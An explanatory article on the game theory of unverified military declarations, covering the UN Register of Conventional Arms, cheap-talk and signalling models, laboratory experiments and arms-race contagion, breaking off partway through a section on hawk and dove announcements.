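# Cheap talk and costly signalling in unverified military declarations

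## What an unverified military declaration is and why rivals doubt it

A military declaration is a state's own statement of what forces, weapons or programmes it has or plans. Governments issue them in treaty annexes, defence white papers and yearly returns to international organisations. Some treaties let inspectors check declarations by counting. Many declarations come with no such right, so a rival government must judge how much to believe using the statement itself, its own intelligence and what it knows of the other side's motives. Game theorists study this problem as signalling, which concerns how someone who knows something can convey it to someone who has reason to doubt them.

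An aggregate declaration gives totals by category, say 4,200 battle tanks, and identifies no individual tank, unit or site. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, published one for its forces in Europe in 1989. A rival can check a list of bases by comparing one of them with its entry, but to check a bare total it must count the whole force. An understatement is also easier to prove than an overstatement. A rival that finds 4,300 tanks knows that the figure of 4,200 was too low, but one that finds 3,900 has learned little, because the other 300 may be in sheds.

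An unverified declaration is one that no agreed inspection checks. A rival may still test part of it with satellites, interception and other intelligence of its own, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means. An unverifiable declaration is one that neither inspection nor the rival's intelligence can test. A count of large warships may be unverified, but it is normally verifiable because satellites can photograph the harbours that warships have to use. A statement about what a government means to do in three years' time is close to unverifiable, and so, perhaps, are some statements about AI programmes. The boundary varies with the rival and over time. A great power with good satellites can test figures that a poor neighbour cannot.

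### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The best-known standing collection of unverified military declarations is the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The General Assembly created it in 1991, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs runs it. Every year the office asks member states how many major weapons they exported and imported in the previous calendar year, in each of seven categories, including battle tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles. Reporting is voluntary, and no inspector checks the reports.

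States may add background information, including how many weapons they hold and how many they bought from their own factories. A General Assembly resolution of December 2025 kept this optional, calling on states "in a position to do so to voluntarily provide" the figures (quoted in UNODA 2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes the older form of this invitation as "a lower level of commitment" than the request for data on transfers.

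The optional part of the report therefore matters most to a worried neighbour and is also harder to check. Both parties to a sale can report it, so if the exporter lists 40 tanks and the importer lists 25, the discrepancy is visible (and reports do sometimes disagree). Only the state itself reports its holdings. The rule also favours states with arms industries, a complaint that the expert group reviewing the Register for the United Nations (2016) considered when it asked why participation had fallen. A country that buys its tanks abroad discloses them as imports, but one that builds its own can file a complete and honest report that leaves out every tank it has. "Nil" reports made up 53 per cent of the 113 submissions in 2007, and such a report means only that the state traded no major weapons that year.

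Participation in the Register fell and has since partly recovered. More than 110 states reported in the early 2000s, by SIPRI's count, and the number hit its all-time low in 2021. UNODA's *Disarmament Yearbook Vol.49 2024* (2025) records 69 reports in 2024, from 36 per cent of member states. UNODA's note of February 2026 gives 71 for the same year, probably because of late arrivals, and 75 for 2025. The newest count is in *Status of Reporting* (2026), a presentation by Nijs, a policy officer at the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat. As of 23 August 2026, Nijs counted 68 reports on the calendar year 2025 in the Register's database and four more on UNODA's website. Members of the treaty can reuse their treaty reports for the Register, which explains part of the recovery, so the rise need not mean that governments have become keener on openness.

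Of the 69 states that reported to the Register in 2024, 15 (about one UN member in thirteen) gave figures for the weapons they held, and five gave figures for purchases from national production. Between 1992 and the 2016 review, 54 states reported their holdings at least once.

The United States, the largest arms exporter, may have withdrawn from the UN Register of Conventional Arms. AmmoLand, a gun-rights outlet that welcomed the move, reported the withdrawal in *Trump Pulls U.S. Out of the UN Register of Conventional Arms* (2026). UNODA's estimate that the Register covers around 90 per cent of the world arms trade depends on steady reporting by the largest exporters. Import reports from US customers would still record some of the sales.

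A state's failure to report is usually poor evidence of a hidden build-up. Of the 163 states that voted for at least one of the 2011 and 2013 resolutions supporting the Register, 69 submitted no reports from 2011 to 2015. The experts suggested that governments might have found the data irrelevant to their own security concerns or lacked the staff and records to compile it.

Wezeman and Wezeman, in *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, count the Register among the three most significant instruments of its kind, along with the UN Report on Military Expenditures and the exchange among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The simplest aggregate declaration is a form in the spending report on which a government enters one number for its whole military budget. Four of the 57 states that reported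 their spending in 2024 used this form.

### Capability and intention

A declaration can convey a state's capability, meaning how much it has, and its intention, meaning what it will do with it. The Register collects data on capability, yet its founders wanted it to affect how states see one another's intentions. The General Assembly's stated purposes for it include enhancing confidence and easing tensions, and UNODA's summary is that "transparency builds trust".

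An accurate declaration may still not reassure a rival, because five hundred tanks can be used to defend a border or to invade. The count helps a neighbour judge the most the owner could attempt this year, but it reveals little about what the owner wants. A government may also be open about its numbers because it expects them to frighten people. Whether a figure reassures a rival therefore depends on whether the rival believes it and on what the rival thinks a state with that many weapons is likely to do. The rest of this section is mostly about whether rivals believe the figure.

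### Why a state might misstate its strength

The standard account of why rivals cannot simply tell each other the truth is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon asks what stops two governments from reaching a settlement, since war is destructive and governments that agreed on how a war would go should be able to find terms that both prefer to fighting.

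His example has two states bargaining over $100, with a war costing each of them $20. If each is certain it would win, each expects 100 − 20 = $80 from fighting and will accept no less in a deal. Together they would need at least $160, so no deal is possible. If they instead share their military secrets and conclude that each has an even chance of winning, each expects 50 − 20 = $30 from war, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better than fighting.

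Private information is what one side knows about its forces, its plans or its willingness to fight that the other cannot observe. In Fearon's view, private information alone explains little about why wars happen, since both sides would gain by sharing it. He points to 1914, when German leaders could have asked the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, but could not have relied on the answers. A government that wants to avoid war also wants to do well in the bargaining, which gives it an incentive to misrepresent what it knows.

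A state may overstate its strength to deter its neighbours, who may leave it alone or give way in a dispute if they think it has more missiles than it does. It may also understate its strength because, as Fearon argues, disclosure could expose a force to attack or spoil the chance of a successful first strike. Fearon adds that a state may hide its willingness to fight so as not to look like the aggressor. A state that has broken an arms control limit will also want to report a figure under the limit, since an honest report would alarm its rivals and might set off the build-up that the limit was meant to prevent.

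Because governments have motives both to overstate and to understate their strength, rivals cannot tell whether a particular figure is too high, too low or accurate. A declared total of 1,000 tanks might come from a weak state with 700, a truthful one with 1,000, or a state with 1,400 that wants to hide its strength. If every government were known to inflate its figures by 30 per cent, rivals could divide by 1.3 and the declarations would be as useful as honest ones. The uncertainty also harms truthful governments, because their figures look exactly like the others.

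Fearon shows the extent of the problem with a simple bargaining model in which one state decides how much to take from another, and the other can first announce what it would fight for. The announcement doesn't change either state's payoffs. If the taker demanded less after a tough announcement, every state would make one, tough or not, and the taker would learn nothing from it. Leaving aside cases where the taker picks its demand at random, it therefore makes the same demand whatever the other state announces, and the risk of war is the same as it would be without the announcement.

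### Types, messages, beliefs and equilibrium

Game theory has terms that make this more precise. For example, a state may have agreed to keep no more than 1,000 tanks. Its type is what it privately knows about itself, here whether it is within the limit. (In other cases, the type might be its true strength or its willingness to arm first.) Its message is what it declares, such as "we have 1,000 tanks". The rival's belief is the probability it assigns to each type. This belief may change after the rival reads the message.

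In an equilibrium, each side does as well as it can given what the other is doing, and the rival's beliefs fit the way each type of state actually behaves. The outcome need not be a good one. Suppose that states over the limit always declare 1,000 tanks, just as honest states do, and that the rival ignores declarations. The rival is right to ignore them because both types declare the same number, and neither type can gain by changing its declaration while the rival ignores it, so this is an equilibrium.

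### Two games that look alike

How the rival acts on its belief depends on what it stands to gain or lose. The usual setting is the security dilemma, in which weapons that one state acquires for defence make a neighbour less safe and lead the neighbour to arm too. Many theorists model it as a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each is tempted to chase a passing hare. In the table, state A picks a row, state B picks a column, and each cell lists A's payoff first. The numbers are made up, and only their relative sizes matter.

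| Stag hunt | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B shows restraint, A does better to do the same (5 against 4), because an arms programme costs money and A has nothing to fear. If B arms, A does better to arm (3 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria. A does not want an arms race and arms only if it fears that B will.

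Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. Restraint earns A an average of 5*p*, while arming earns 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 75 per cent. B reassures A when it raises A's confidence that B will not exploit A's restraint past this threshold, so that A chooses restraint. Raising *p* from 50 to 70 per cent would give A new information, but A would still arm.

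Now suppose each side gets 6 instead of 4 from arming against a restrained opponent, perhaps because the weapon would let its owner dictate terms, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A arms** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here A does better to arm whatever B does. It gets 6 rather than 5 if B restrains, and 3 rather than 0 if B arms. Both end up with 3 when they could have had 5. This resembles the bad outcome of the stag hunt, but fear is not the cause. A would arm even if it were certain that B had disarmed, so neither a declaration nor a perfect inspection could persuade it to restrain. Restraint may still be possible if the two meet repeatedly and can punish each other's cheating. Declarations can reassure only a state that would like to restrain but doubts that the other side will. Governments often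 do not know which of the two tables describes the other side, and which table applies can also be part of a state's type.

### What a claim does to a rival's belief

Suppose the rival, based on its intelligence and past experience, thinks the state is 60 per cent likely to be within the limit of 1,000 tanks. What should the rival think after the state declares that it is?

Suppose there are 100 such states, 60 within the limit and 40 over it. All 60 compliant states truthfully claim compliance. If all 40 violators make the same claim, the rival hears 100 identical claims, of which 60 are true. The rival put the chance that a state was compliant at 60 per cent before the declaration, and the declaration gives it no reason to change that estimate.

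Suppose instead that a quarter of the 40 violators, for whatever reason, will not make the false claim. Ten keep quiet and 30 lie. The rival now hears 90 claims, of which 60, or 67 per cent, are true. The rival has learned something from the claim without any inspection, purely because some of the states that might have lied did not.

In general, if the rival starts with belief *c* that the state complies, and a share *f* of violators make the false claim, then its belief after hearing the claim is *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*). With *c* at 60 per cent, the belief rises as *f* falls, to 75 per cent if half the violators hold back, 86 per cent if three quarters do, and certainty if all of them do. Suppose that, in the stag hunt, a state within the limit will restrain and a state over it will arm. The rival needed more than 75 per cent confidence in the state's restraint to stop arming, so the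 rise from 60 to 67 per cent changes its belief but not its decision. More than half the violators would have to hold back before it stopped arming.

A more suspicious rival is much harder to persuade. If its belief in compliance starts at 20 per cent, the same refusal by a quarter of the violators raises it only to 25 per cent, and eleven in twelve would have to refuse to raise it to 75. This weakens the hope that declarations will calm a bitter rivalry, where the starting belief is likely to be low.

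The same arithmetic applies to states that declare nothing. In the example so far, every compliant state makes a declaration, so silence reveals a violator. Real reporting is much patchier, as in the Register. Suppose that only 30 of the 60 compliant states bother to report, and that only 15 of the 40 violators do, because some share that lack of interest and others are reluctant to lie. A claim of compliance still raises the rival's belief to 67 per cent, since 30 of the 45 claims are true. But 30 of the 55 silent states are also compliant, so silence lowers that belief only from 60 to about 55 per cent. A violator that would rather not lie can therefore stay silent and be hard to distinguish from the compliant states that didn't report.

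In all these cases, how much a rival learns from a declaration depends on *f*, the share of violators willing to make the false claim. If *f* equals the share of honest states that make the true claim, the rival learns nothing, however detailed or solemn the declaration. If *f* is lower, the rival learns something even without inspectors. A violator gains from being believed, so it needs some reason not to lie, and the open question is what that reason could be.

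## Cheap talk: when costless statements carry information

A false declaration can backfire even if nobody exposes it. A weak state that claims a huge arsenal may frighten its neighbour into arming, which may be worse for the weak state than the neighbour knowing the truth. This gives it a reason not to exaggerate too far, so the neighbour can learn something from what it declares.

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Losses caused by the listener's response do not count as a cost of sending it. The political scientist Robert Trager gives an example in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010). If a state must pay $100 to send a message, the message is a costly signal. If the message is free to send, it is cheap talk, even if the listener believes it and takes $100 from the sender as a result.

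Some declarations are not cheap talk even though nobody checks them. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, point out that a firm's tax bill depends on the profit it reports, whatever the tax office believes. Similarly, if a treaty obliges a state to scrap every tank it declares above 1,000, the state loses tanks by declaring a higher figure.

### How much a rival can believe

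The basic theory comes from *Strategic Information Transmission*, by the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982). In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, the receiver reads it and acts, and the action determines how well both do. The two players' interests are similar but not identical, and *b* measures the gap between them.

Suppose a state has between 0 and 1,000 missiles, and its rival thinks every number equally likely. The rival decides how many missiles to prepare for. Preparing for too few leaves it exposed, and preparing for too many wastes money. The owner wants the rival to be a little more cautious than the truth warrants, so that the rival leaves it alone, but not so alarmed that it starts a build-up. Say the owner wants the rival to prepare for 50 more missiles than the owner has. On a scale from 0 to 1, this bias, *b*, is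 1/20. If *m* is the true number and *y* is the number the rival prepares for, both on that scale, the rival loses (*y* − *m*)² and the owner loses (*y* − *m* − *b*)².

The rival cannot believe exact figures here. If it did, a state with 100 missiles would declare 150. If the rival subtracted 50 to adjust, the state would declare 200. Whatever the rival subtracts, the state does better by adding 50 more than that, so the rival cannot settle on a discount.

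Costless statements can carry information when they use rough categories. Suppose the rival takes "small" to mean 0 to 133 missiles, "medium" to mean 133 to 467 and "large" to mean 467 to 1,000, and prepares for the middle of the declared range, which is 67, 300 or 733. A state with 100 missiles would like the rival to prepare for 150. If it says "small", the rival prepares for 83 too few. If it says "medium", the rival prepares for 150 too many. The state therefore does best to say "small", which is true, because "medium" would exaggerate by much more than it wants.

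The cuts fall at 133 and 467 because a state at a cut must be indifferent between the two messages. A state with 133 missiles wants the rival to prepare for 183, and the middles of the two neighbouring bands, 67 and 300, are both about 117 away from that. More generally, a state at a cut wants a response *b* above the cut, and this must lie halfway between the middles of the neighbouring bands. The halfway point is above the cut by a quarter of the difference between the bands' lengths, so each band must be 4*b* longer than the one below it.

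In the example, 4*b* is 200 missiles, and the bands are 133, 333 and 533 missiles long. A fourth band is impossible, because four bands, each 200 longer than the last, would need more than 1,200 missiles. In general, *N* bands fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. The table gives the results for other gaps. The last column is the root-mean-square error left in the rival's estimate after it hears the most informative message it can believe.

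| Exaggeration the owner wants | Most bands possible | Cuts between bands | Rival's remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 missiles (*b* = 1/100) | 7 | 23, 86, 189, 331, 514, 737 | 57 |
| 50 missiles (*b* = 1/20) | 3 | 133, 467 | 126 |
| 125 missiles (*b* = 1/8) | 2 | 250 | 191 |
| 250 missiles or more (*b* ≥ 1/4) | 1 | none | 289 |

With a gap of 250 missiles, a second band would have to be 1,000 missiles longer than the first, which leaves no room for the first. That leaves only a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the rival ignores them. The rival's error stays at 289, the same as before any message.

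Babbling is also possible when *b* is small, since a state has no reason to choose its words carefully if its rival ignores them. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that both sides would prefer the largest possible number of bands if they could choose before the sender learned its own number. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori 2021) corrects mistakes in their original proof that equilibria take the form of bands, and the theorem stands. Farrell and Gibbons add a reason to expect real communication wherever it is possible, at least in a simple game where the receiver chooses between two actions. An ignored sender can ask for attention and point out that it would have no motive to make this particular claim if the claim were false. The receiver can check that reasoning, so it seems to have little reason to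 keep ignoring the sender.

### Why a band may deserve more belief than a total

A government can publish an exact figure, say 612 missiles. In the example with a gap of 50, its rival should read 612 only as "large", because a state with 560 or 700 could have published the same number. An exact total is less credible than a band in the sense that the rival can take the band literally but can infer only a band from the total.

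Central banks face a similar problem. Farrell and Gibbons cite a 1989 model by Jeremy Stein in which the US Federal Reserve can make believable announcements about its future policy only if they are imprecise. *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness* (2022) provides some experimental support. In its experiment, senders were more accurate, and receivers trusted them more, when the rules allowed imprecise messages as well as precise ones.

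The rival learns most from the claims the state would least like to make, because those cover the narrowest bands. When the state wants to look strong, "small" is a more precise claim than "large". The pattern reverses for a state that wants to look weaker than it is, perhaps because it has broken a treaty limit. If it wants the rival to prepare for 50 fewer missiles than it has, the cuts move to 533 and 867. "Large" then places the force within a range of 133 missiles, while "small" could mean anything up to 533.

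All this assumes that the rival knows which way the state wants to mislead it, and by how much. Real rivals often don't, and a low figure that would be informative from a state that wants to deter is nearly worthless from one that wants to hide a build-up. Exact totals also have an advantage outside the model, because intelligence can contradict them more easily than a band. The state then has a reason to fear being caught, so its declaration is no longer pure cheap talk.

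### When every state wants to look strong

Crawford and Sobel's bands depend on a weak state and a strong state wanting different reactions from the rival. Trager explains the condition with job applicants. An employer with a well-paid post and a badly paid one cannot rely on applicants' claims about their experience, since all of them want the better pay. But if the well-paid post is for a pilot and the other is for a flight steward, the employer can put some trust in applicants' claims about their flying hours, because a novice who lied would have to fly the plane.

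In a dispute over territory or money, every state is in the position of the first group of applicants. Suppose two states dispute $100. The first decides how much to take, and the second will fight if it is left with less than its minimum, which is $40 if it is tough and $20 if it is weak. The first state takes $60 if it believes the second is tough and $80 if it believes the second is weak. A weak state that passes for tough keeps $40 instead of $20, so it makes the same announcement as a tough one.

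This is why announcements made no difference in Fearon's bargaining model. It is an extreme case of the problem of the gap, because the weak state wants its opponent to be as cautious as possible, not just slightly more cautious. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, no cheap talk can work at all. Thomas Schelling, a founder of modern deterrence theory, had written much earlier that words are "not inherently credible when they emanate from an adversary". Fearon was more careful about real diplomacy, and Trager quotes a later article in which he wrote that the importance of cheap talk in international disputes "remains unclear".

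### Statements that are dangerous to make

Trager's reply to Fearon starts with a case in which talk seems to have worked. In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered, as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The German ambassador thought it entirely natural for the Tsar to have expected such a guarantee, so Russia learned something from the answer. From then on Russia took German support for Austria into account, and one Russian diplomat wrote that his government gave up the idea of war because of the warning. Yet the answer was costless. Germany gave it in private, where German voters and newspapers could not hold it to its word, and phrased it too guardedly to stake much of its reputation on it.

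In Fearon's model, a state that hears a threat can only give way or stand firm. In Trager's, it can also look for new allies, build arms, mobilise or strike first, which makes threats dangerous for the state that makes them. Suppose a threat brings an even chance of winning the dispute and an even chance of making an enemy, a loss of 6. A state that values what is in dispute at 10 gains 5 − 3 = 2 on average by making the threat, while one that values it at 4 gets 2 − 3 = −1 and does better to say nothing. Only a state that cares a great deal makes the threat, so the other side has reason to believe it. In Trager's simulations, talk of this sort makes conflict less likely. Trager later argued in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (2013) that the amount a state demands can also be informative.

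The 1876 case is a single example, and Trager's mechanism needs a relationship worth protecting. Two states that already treat each other as enemies have little left to lose by making threats. The mechanism also makes only alarming statements believable. A government takes a risk when it announces a larger arsenal than its neighbours expected, but there is no such risk in announcing a modest one, so a state planning an attack would willingly do that too.

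Trager's second result makes this problem worse. A state that is determined to fight if necessary may pretend to care little about the dispute, because its opponent would use a warning to prepare. Sometimes the opponent would have given way if it had known, so a costless message could have prevented the war. A rival that understands this has less reason to be reassured by a quiet neighbour or a low figure.

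In *Cheap talk diplomacy, voluntary negotiations, and variable bargaining power* (2011), Kristopher Ramsay reaches a similar conclusion by letting states choose whether to negotiate and letting their bargaining power vary. He finds that cheap talk then coordinates what the two sides do, reveals information and changes the probability of war, none of which it does in the standard model. Haggling over a price shows why a choice about negotiating might matter. A buyer who seems eager keeps the seller talking but gets a worse price, while a buyer who seems indifferent may lose the seller. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, describe earlier work by Farrell and Gibbons in which this trade-off lets costless statements about wanting to negotiate have an effect.

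Cheap talk is even more likely to work when a state is unsure what its opponent wants rather than how hard it would fight. In *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict*, two states bargain over a policy, and one does not know which policy the other prefers. Cheap talk can then bring about peace, and do so more easily the less the proposer knew at the start. Similarly, if two neighbours disagree about where to put a fence, one who wants it in the middle gains nothing by asking for it at the far end, since he might get it there. A statement such as "we want a buffer zone ten kilometres deep" could be believable for the same reason, even when the same government's tank figures are not. Fearon's argument still applies to a government that would take as much land as it could get.

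### Allies, rivals and voters reading the same figure

Governments publish many declarations, so a figure meant for a rival also reaches allies, voters and arms manufacturers. Farrell and Gibbons study a sender who faces two audiences, each of which chooses its own action. Honest talk in private with one audience is possible if, whatever the truth is, the sender loses nothing with that audience by telling the truth rather than lying. It is possible in public if, whatever the truth is, the sender has no net loss from honesty when its gains and losses with both audiences are added together.

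A state's force may be weak or strong. The state wants its rival to think the force is strong, so that the rival won't attack, and its ally to think the force is weak, so that the ally will send military aid. The numbers are invented, as in the earlier games.

| True state of its force | Gain from telling the rival the truth | Gain from telling the ally the truth | Gain from telling both in public |
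|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Strong | 3 | −2 | 1 |

In private, the state would tell its rival that it is strong and its ally that it is weak, whatever the truth, so neither would have reason to believe it. In public, it has to tell both the same thing, and it always does better by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Discipline can also be one-sided. A state with strong reasons to be honest with its ally and only weak reasons to deceive its rival will be honest in public, which benefits the rival.

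Publicity can also do harm. Suppose two governments both want to avoid an arms race, and each would gain 1 by truthfully telling the other in private whether it is weak or strong. If admitting weakness in public would lose a government 3 with its voters, a weak state's total payoff from honesty falls to −2. It will claim to be strong instead, so its rival can no longer believe a public claim of strength, even from a strong state. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and suggest it might happen at summits and treaty talks, where negotiators who had to speak in public might do nothing but posture. The same figure can therefore deserve more or less belief in a private exchange between two defence ministries than in a public return to the United Nations, depending on who else will read it.

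A government may also prefer to say nothing even when it could publish an honest figure. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with one promotion and two candidates who will both stay as long as each has a decent chance of getting it. If the boss reveals who will get it, the other leaves. A government might likewise be content for a rival to cautiously assume the government is strong and for an ally to cautiously assume it needs help. Any believable figure would undermine one of these assumptions. In laboratory experiments, Battaglini and Makarov found that adding a second receiver changed communication between the sender and the first (*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*).

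### Checkable figures and the meaning of silence

A different theory applies when states can prove what they declare, for instance by opening their bases. Kartik traces it in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose that five states have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 missiles, and that each wants its rival to think it has as few as possible. If none of them discloses its total, the rival assumes the average, 300. The states with 100 and 200 are therefore better off opening their bases. The average among the silent states is then 400, so the state with 300 opens its bases too, followed by the state with 400. The last state can stay silent, but the rival now knows that it has 500. Economists call this unravelling. The rival learns every state's total without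 any state being forced to disclose it, because the rival takes silence as a sign of a large arsenal.

Without a means of proof, a state with 500 missiles can declare 100 as easily as a state with 100 can. The rival cannot tell the two apart from their reports, so it has no reason to think worse of a state that stays silent. This is true of most unverified declarations, though the rival's own intelligence may restore some of the effect where it can check a figure. Kartik studies intermediate cases, in which a state can lie but is penalised for it.

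Unravelling can also stop early when silence has innocent causes. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who tests a product and sometimes gets no clear result. The seller announces a good result but keeps quiet about a bad one, and so passes for someone whose result was unclear. Suppose that half of the states at each level have no staff to compile a report. A rival should then estimate that a silent state has about 343 missiles. The states with 100, 200 and 300 still do better to prove their figures if they can, but those with 400 and 500 can hide among the states that had no staff.

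In 2024, roughly twelve in thirteen UN members left their holdings out of the Register of Conventional Arms. If that share of states kept silent for innocent reasons, a rival would estimate that a silent state had about 305 missiles, hardly more than its initial estimate of 300. So a rival would learn little from an empty entry in the Register, even if every figure in the Register came with proof.

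### What people do in laboratories

Historical records make a poor test of these theories, because governments seldom talk without also moving troops or spending money. Economists have therefore tested them on students. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) ran a version of Crawford and Sobel's game at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number to the sender, who then sent the receiver either that number or a false one. The receiver picked an action from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the number drawn. The sender earned most if the action exceeded that number by *d*, which the experimenters set at 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. No two students met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

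The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what the students did. A correlation of 1 means two quantities move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Gap *d* | Most that a receiver could learn in theory | Number drawn and message: theory | Found | Number drawn and action: theory | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the exact number | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
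| 1.2 | "1 or 3" or "5, 7 or 9" | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | "1" or "more than 1" | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | nothing | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The main idea held up, since messages became less informative as the gap grew. But in the last three rows senders revealed more than they should have in theory, which the experimenters call overcommunication. With *d* at 4, where messages should have carried no information, senders' claims were inflated but still informative. When a sender claimed to have seen a 5, the true number was 1 in 44 per cent of cases and averaged 3.25.

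Receivers did not benefit from the senders' extra honesty. With *d* at 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have averaged about 72 points a round. The actual receivers averaged 66, while the senders averaged 37, compared with 29 in theory. Receivers trusted the messages too much, and there was no sign of learning over 31 rounds. At the two middle gaps, receivers' actions tracked the true number slightly less closely than in theory.

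Later experiments have mostly agreed. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, review 25 years of them and find good support for the claim that people reveal less as their interests diverge, but little or none for the theory's exact predictions. Some of the excess honesty may be calculated. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, found that most of the senders who told the truth were acting in their own interest, given what they expected of the other side. The difficulty of the game may also explain some of it. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese subjects, found overcommunication again, but behaviour was closer to theory when the game had three possible numbers instead of five. A defence ministry with trained analysts and months to think is probably closer to theory than the students in these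 experiments, though nobody has tested that.

Tingley and Walter tested a harder case, in which the two sides' interests conflict and talk should have no effect. Each defender faced eight entrants in turn. An entrant could challenge or stay out, and a challenged defender could fight or give way. One defender in three was strong and preferred to fight. The others were weak, and earned 160 points by giving way but only 70 by fighting. Later entrants saw how a defender had responded to earlier challenges. After five repetitions without messages, the experimenters let each defender tell only the current entrant whether it would fight. Since weak defenders wanted to seem strong, entrants should have ignored the threats.

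Threats deterred entrants at first. In the first period, 83 per cent of entrants challenged when there were no messages, and 38 per cent did so after a threat. Defenders threatened to fight 91 per cent of the time. Weak defenders also became more likely to fight in the first period, by about 16 percentage points on average, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect on entrants had disappeared by the third period, and later threats, if anything, made a challenge slightly more likely. By then entrants could see how the defender had behaved, and relied on that.

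The main comparisons rest on 16 subjects, all of whom played without messages first, so some of the change may reflect practice. Tingley and Walter doubt this, because behaviour had changed little over the earlier repetitions. They suspect that some students had not fully understood the game, so a threat at least identified a defender who had. They also mention a reluctance to lie and a wish to be consistent as possible explanations. Tingley and Walter think it likely that such explanations carry over to governments, but did not test this. If any does, an unchecked declaration would matter most between states that know little about each other, and least between old rivals that know each other's past conduct well. The entrants in their game also had nothing to declare, unlike two states that must each decide whether to arm.

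## Whether talk alone can prevent an arms race

Crawford and Sobel's theory has one speaker and one listener, so it doesn't cover two governments that each send messages and then decide whether to arm based on what they hear. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model this case in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. They find that costless messages can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero, provided that very few governments would arm regardless of what their rival did.

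### How a few aggressive governments can start a race

Two governments choose at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Building costs *c*, which can include political as well as financial costs. A government that builds while its rival does not gains *μ* from having the better arsenal, and one that refrains while its rival builds loses *d*. The table gives the payoffs to the government choosing the row.

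| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −*c* | *μ* − *c* |
| **Refrain** | −*d* | 0 |

Baliga and Sjöström assume that *d* is larger than any possible *c*, so a government that is sure its rival will build does better to build too. If it is sure its rival will not build, it builds only when *c* is less than *μ*, so a government with *c* below *μ* always builds. Two governments with higher costs are in a stag hunt, and both would prefer that neither built.

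Each government knows its own cost but not its rival's. It knows only how costs vary among governments, which Baliga and Sjöström write as *F*(*c*), the share of governments whose cost is *c* or less. They think it reasonable to treat the two costs as unrelated, because one leader's taste for prestige or need to please a domestic constituency is a poor guide to the other's.

In an invented example, costs range evenly from 0 to 1, *d* is 1.5 and *μ* is 0.01. Only 1 per cent of governments would arm whatever the other side did, and 98 per cent of pairs are in a stag hunt. Yet without communication, every government arms in the only equilibrium.

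This happens through a kind of contagion. A government with a cost of 0.02 would refrain if it were sure its rival would too. But there is a 1 per cent chance that its rival always arms, so refraining brings an expected loss of 0.015 and also gives up a likely gain of 0.01. Together these exceed the cost of building, so the government builds. A government that puts the chance of its rival building at *q* will build if its own cost is below (1 − *q*)*μ* + *qd*. When *q* is 1 per cent, that threshold is about 0.025, so 2.5 per cent of governments build. Their rivals then face a 2.5 per cent chance, which raises the threshold to 0.047. Further steps raise it to 0.08, 0.13, 0.20, 0.31, 0.48 and 0.72, and the next takes it past 1, so every government builds.

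The idea goes back to Schelling, who in 1960 imagined a householder with a gun meeting an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. The political scientist Robert Jervis had suggested that arms spirals happen partly because governments do not understand them, but in Baliga and Sjöström's model governments understand the spiral perfectly and still arm.

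Suppose every government with a cost below *c* builds. A government with cost *c* then loses *F*(*c*)*d* on average if it refrains. If it builds, it pays *c*, minus any gain from being the only one armed. So if *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* at every level of cost, each government in turn does better to build, and the chain continues until all of them do. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. The example meets it because *F*(*c*)*d* = 1.5*c*, which is never less than *c*.

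The condition can easily fail. If 1 per cent of governments always arm and the other 99 per cent have costs close to 0.5, an ordinary government risks an average loss of 0.015 by refraining, while building would cost it about 0.5. It therefore refrains, and the chain stops at once. Andrew Kydd's model of trust has no contagion of this kind because its states are either greedy or want only security. The contagion can occur only if there are governments at every step from aggressive to peaceful and each side is quite unsure where the other falls. That probably describes two states with new and secretive leaders better than two old rivals that know each other's politics.

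### Why the middle types say "hawk"

Baliga and Sjöström point out that a treaty to stop the race is only cheap talk if nobody can enforce it. In their model, each government therefore announces either "hawk" or "dove" before the two decide whether to build. The announcements are public and simultaneous.

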